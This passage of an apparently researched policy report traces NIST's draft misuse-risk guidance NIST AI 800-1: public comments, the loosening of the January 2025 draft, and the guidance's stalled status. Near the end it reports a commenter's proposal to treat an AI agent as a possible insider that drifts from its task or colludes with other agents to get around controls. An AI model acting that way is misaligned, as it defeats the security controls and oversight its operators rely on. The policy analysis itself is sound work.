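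These arguments are strongest for deliberate discrimination and sabotage, which fit AISI's definition of misuse. They are weaker for ordinary bias and hallucination, which AISI had left to other guidance, including NIST's broader framework for managing AI risks. CDT and Data & Society feared that developers would take the omission as permission to care less about harm to marginalized groups.

EPIC and NetChoice had opposite complaints about the guidance's legal force. EPIC called for "strong incentive structures and accountability mechanisms" so that companies would faithfully adopt the practices, but its comments did not specify any. NetChoice argued that the practices would already be close to mandatory, because government buyers, state legislatures, courts, investors and insurers rely on NIST standards. SIIA gave the example of Colorado's AI law, which incorporates NIST guidance, and urged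 AISI to consider what would happen if regulators required each practice.

NetChoice also argued that NIST lacked the authority to issue such guidance, citing recent Supreme Court decisions against agencies that claim sweeping powers without clear permission from Congress. But NIST had not claimed the power to make anyone comply. If Colorado requires companies to follow a NIST document, the obligation comes from Colorado's legislature.

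EPIC and NetChoice could each be right about different companies. A company that depends on government contracts might have little choice but to follow the guidance, while a developer without such contracts could ignore it if it were willing to risk a lawsuit.

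## What the January 2025 draft changed, and what became of the guidance

AISI released the second draft on January 15, 2025. It included much more help with testing for developers and separate advice for other companies, but it dropped the recommendation that developers decide in advance how much risk was too much. Five days later, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the guidance. No final version had been found by December 2026.

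### The changes NIST announced

Both drafts have seven objectives, though AISI reworded every one. The number of practices fell from 21 to 20 because AISI merged one about model theft into another. In its announcement, NIST named five improvements, covering model evaluations, marginal risk, open-weight models, the supply chain, and two fields of special concern.

AISI kept the instruction to describe each test "in enough detail to reproduce it" and specified that this means describing "data collection, preprocessing, prompts, inference parameters, and evaluator models". (Inference parameters are the settings used to run the model.) Developers that might have recorded only a score and a general description can now use this list to see what else to include.

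A new appendix also explains what developers can learn from different tests. A model that fails a test much easier than the real misuse probably can't manage the misuse either. If it passes, the developer has learned little and has to run a harder test. AISI warned that easy tests were already becoming less useful for some chemical and biological risks, because the best models often matched human experts on them.

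The first draft had asked developers to compare a model with "alternative resources" available to an attacker. In the second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute (AISI) wrote that the whole document applies to marginal risk, which it defined as "the additional or novel misuse risk that a model introduces". A developer should therefore make the same comparison when deciding whether to release a model, and can reasonably conclude that the model needs fewer safeguards if it adds little to what attackers already have. But AISI did not repeat the comparison in the practices on release, and it set no fixed baseline, so risk could still build up over a series of releases.

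In July, AISI advised developers of open-weight models to "consider when it is appropriate" to publish the weights. In January, it suggested that they first offer the model through an API "to understand its impacts". After publishing the weights, they would keep a channel for reports of misuse and work with hosting sites to deal with versions intended for misuse. This advice is easier to act on, but an API trial mostly shows what people do while the safeguards are in place, and anyone who downloads the weights can try to remove those safeguards.

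In July, AISI wrote that deployers, outside auditors, government agencies and some others "are not the focus of this document". The second draft has a section on everyone besides the original developer, divided into eight groups ranging from cloud providers to the public. It advises hosting platforms to adopt terms of service that reduce misuse and to monitor for violations. It advises companies that build applications to start from what the original developer tells them about a model's risks, then pay particular attention to the objectives on safeguards and monitoring. The original developer still has the main role, but it now has a list of partners to share information with.

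The last and longest of the five changes added two appendices, one on chemical and biological misuse and one on cyber misuse. Together they take up more pages than the seven objectives.

The chemical and biological appendix starts with possible attackers and the technical, operational or motivational barriers that stop them. A developer then ranks scenarios by how severe the harm would be, how much the model would add to the risk, and how likely the model is to help someone past a barrier. Tests range from automated question sets to uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model. AISI suggested looking closely at the best performers in these studies, since a few people may gain a lot even when the average gain is modest.

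The same appendix sorts capabilities by their balance of benefit and harm. A developer might check the identity of people who use the model for ordinary research help, but severely restrict capabilities with almost no legitimate use. AISI also encouraged developers to get threat information from government agencies. This may ease the shortage of weapons expertise at AI companies, which AISI had noted in July.

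The cyber appendix distinguishes three ways a model could make attacks worse. "Automation" lets the same attackers carry out more attacks, "attainment" makes their attacks more likely to succeed, and "accessibility" brings in people who could not attack before. A developer worried about an unskilled ransom gang would be concerned mainly with accessibility, so it should test how much the model helps beginners rather than experts.

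### The changes NIST did not announce

Other changes made the guidance looser. The wording of six practices shows the main ones:

| Practice | July 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1, planning | "Identify a level of misuse risk which the organization considers unacceptable" | "Map anticipated model capabilities to appropriate risk mitigations" |
| 3.2, theft | "Adjust or halt" development until the risk is within "defined risk thresholds" | "Adjust or halt" development on learning of "an increased risk" |
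| 4.2, red teams | "External experts that are meaningfully independent" | Independence is one of several "factors" in choosing the team |
| 5.3, release | "Modified, delayed, or canceled" | "Modified or delayed" |
| 6.3, reporting | "Protections for internal reporting" | Also covers concerns from the public |
| 7.2, disclosure | "To promote accountability" | "To advance the science of AI safety" |

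The first draft's planning stage centered on a risk threshold. Under the second draft, developers would instead work out which safeguards each dangerous capability would need. They should still consider their "risk tolerances" and record at release that the risk was within them, but AISI no longer asked them to write those tolerances down before testing. A company that wanted to release a model could therefore see the test results first and then choose a tolerance to fit them.

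The new approach resembles the capability thresholds that Schuett and colleagues had recommended, but it doesn't include guidance for developers to name a test result at which the safeguards become necessary. The second draft also changes the margin of safety to an allowance for the risk estimate being wrong. In the U.S. AI Safety Institute's first draft, it was the gap between the estimated risk and the company's limit.

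AISI kept a weaker form of the instruction to halt development. It still advised companies to develop a model that depends on secrecy only when they have dealt sufficiently with the risk of theft. But it dropped the separate practice of comparing predicted risk with the company's risk tolerance before building a more dangerous model.

The January 2025 draft also kept the heading that NetChoice had attacked, with almost the same wording: "Stop developing a model if it presents significant misuse risk". But it changed the last resort in the accompanying text from "not develop the model at all" to "delaying the development of the model".

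The change to Practice 7.2 may matter most. In the July draft, AISI asked companies to give detailed records to people who were independent of them and free to publicize their failings. In the January draft, it asked them to share the records with other developers, deployers and similar organizations "as appropriate". These organizations may learn a lot from the records, but many are the company's customers, suppliers or competitors, and none has to be independent of it. The public still gets transparency reports, which now also cover tests done after release and plans for improvement. AISI still describes outside auditors as a source of accountability, but it doesn't tell developers to give them the records.

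The January 2025 draft made few cuts to the guidance on employees who report problems. It still recommends that companies protect and reward these employees, and also that they keep an internal summary of weaknesses in their tests and errors in their disclosures. The safe harbor for outside researchers hardly changed either. Stanford HAI had asked for a definition of good-faith research and a way to appeal, but AISI added neither.

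### Who could claim credit

NIST said that outside input had "meaningfully strengthened" the guidelines. Its Federal Register notice, *Request for Comments on AISI's Draft Document* (2025), also attributed changes to public comments in general. Neither source links any specific change to a particular group.

The AI Alliance claimed more, writing that NIST "adopted many of our recommendations". It had asked for NTIA's marginal-risk standard. AISI adopted the term but did not set out NTIA's three conditions in its scope section. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, TechFreedom and the Princeton researchers had also pressed AISI on marginal risk, so the Alliance can claim at most part of the credit for that change.

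The Center for AI Policy was more careful. It was pleased by changes "aligned with our earlier feedback", such as more detail on timing across a model's life cycle. IAPS, another AI policy group, had responded to the first draft by asking AISI to reorganize the objectives to follow that life cycle. AISI kept the seven objectives and added a diagram that matches them to its stages.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) said that AISI had incorporated "several of the themes" in CDT's first comments, and singled out the advice for companies other than developers. The text supports this. CDT also thanked AISI for being more explicit about what the guidance leaves out, which the text less clearly supports. The July draft named bias, discrimination and hallucination as excluded risks, while the January draft says only that it does not address all important risks.

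Some of the closest matches involve groups that have not, as far as is known, claimed credit:

- The new checklist for describing tests includes all four kinds of detail that Stanford HAI had listed.
- The Princeton researchers had wanted developers to help likely targets defend themselves. AISI added a category of safeguards for this, including work with cybersecurity professionals to fix vulnerabilities.
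- The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had wanted it made clear that companies need not publish their documentation. AISI now says the documents may be for "internal record-keeping or external information sharing".
- SIIA had wanted AISI to label some practices "aspirational". AISI removed that word from its description of the objectives, but added a footnote that current science may not allow companies to achieve some of them fully.

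Such a close match makes it plausible that the comments, especially Stanford's, influenced the changes, but other commenters may have asked for the same things. Comparing ARI's requests with the changes would require its filing.

AISI was less receptive to calls for firmer limits. It did not adopt MIRI's red lines or its proposal for outsiders to approve thresholds. It also did not adopt the proposal by Schuett and colleagues to tell developers to withhold the weights of a model more capable than any existing one.

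### What commenters still wanted in March 2025

The second round of comments closed on March 15, 2025. The Center for AI Policy asked AISI to recommend that companies decide what levels of risk are unacceptable before measuring risk, which would have restored much of the old Practice 2.1. It wanted companies to promise not to retaliate against employees who raise concerns in good faith. It also asked for clearer advice on which documents to share, and for an appendix of release options with varying openness, much like the "gradients of access" that Mozilla had proposed.

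Americans for Responsible Innovation also asked for companies to report security incidents as well as confirmed misuse. In 2024, the Center for Data Innovation had asked for a way to report misuse after release, which Practice 7.3 already provided. That practice originally covered "incidents and hazards", but AISI narrowed its title to "misuse incidents" in January 2025. A theft of model weights might therefore go unreported until someone used the weights to cause harm.

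CDT mainly wanted developers to consult independent experts when writing threat profiles and designing tests, include them in red teams, and let outside evaluators examine models before release. It argued that these experts should include social scientists, who may know more than engineers about how criminals behave. The January draft was less firm about independent red teams than the July draft, so CDT was partly asking AISI to restore something it had just weakened.

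CDT also worried that monitoring for misuse would mean reading people's private conversations. It recommended methods that show a developer only anonymized, aggregated information about what users ask. Those methods can reveal a new pattern of misuse, but they are less useful for blocking the person responsible, which AISI also recommended, because blocking requires linking the activity to an account.

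In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* (2025), Steve Kelly, the think tank's chief trust officer, proposed a Practice 6.6, under which developers would study which misuse they caught, which they missed and why safeguards failed, then share the lessons. AISI already asked developers to check their detection systems periodically, so the main additions were studying failed responses and sharing the lessons.

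Kelly also proposed that AISI's advice on theft treat the AI model as a possible insider. The advice already covered employees who might help an attacker. An AI agent with legitimate access might drift from its assigned task or collude with other agents to get around controls. AISI had defined misuse as something a person does deliberately, so it would have needed a wider scope to deal with this properly. The Center for AI Policy suggested a separate document on misalignment and loss of control. It had already asked for guidance on misalignment in the first round, in its *CAIP Comment on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*.

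The most technical requests came from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a biosecurity group. Its *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) praised the chemical and biological appendix but said it left developers with no good way to know which safeguards work. The center suggested that uplift studies give different groups of people versions of a model with different levels of protection. If people with the protected version learned as much as the others, the safeguard would have little effect.

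The center also wanted AISI to tell developers plainly not to test a model by having people make dangerous, transmissible agents. AISI had written that organizations "typically find it valuable" to use safe substitutes, while noting that laboratory work close to the real task usually gives the most reliable evidence. A developer under pressure to prove its results are real might take that note as a reason to make the dangerous agent. The center's request would make testing somewhat less accurate, but it would rule out safety tests that could cause an outbreak.

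Its largest objection was that AISI had written the guidance with language models in mind. The center wanted the guidance to cover biological AI models, which can help analyze or design biological sequences and structures, and argued that the most capable ones already meet the definition of a dual-use foundation model. That claim is debatable, because the definition requires a model to apply "across a wide range of contexts". The center had a stronger case for testing whether general-purpose models can help non-experts use biological models, since general-purpose models are clearly within AISI's scope.

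### From executive order to unfinished draft

Biden's Executive Order 14110 required NIST to write the guidance and attached to it a duty to report red-team results. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before these comments arrived, ending both requirements.

NIST could continue without the order, though. Its January notice had also cited the law that sets out the agency's functions, and the draft also cited the National AI Initiative Act. NIST kept the comment period open and was still inviting responses when it updated its announcement on February 4.

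In a June 2025 presentation, NIST (2025) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick planned to "reform" AISI into CAISI. CAISI would remain within NIST and serve as industry's main government contact for testing and joint research on commercial AI. According to NIST, it later evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Such evaluations could draw on the draft's appendices, but they are not evidence that anyone was still working on the guidance.

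By December 2026, the center had another name, given in the title of NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The new name fits the Trump administration's campaign to replace "AI" with "SI", for "Super Intelligence". Hendrix (2026) described that campaign in November in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*

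No notice replacing or withdrawing NIST AI 800-1 had turned up by then either. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024), a web page last updated on January 17, 2025, still lists the document as a second public draft open for comment, with a deadline that passed 21 months ago. NIST may have shelved the work without announcing it, or may have stopped updating the page.
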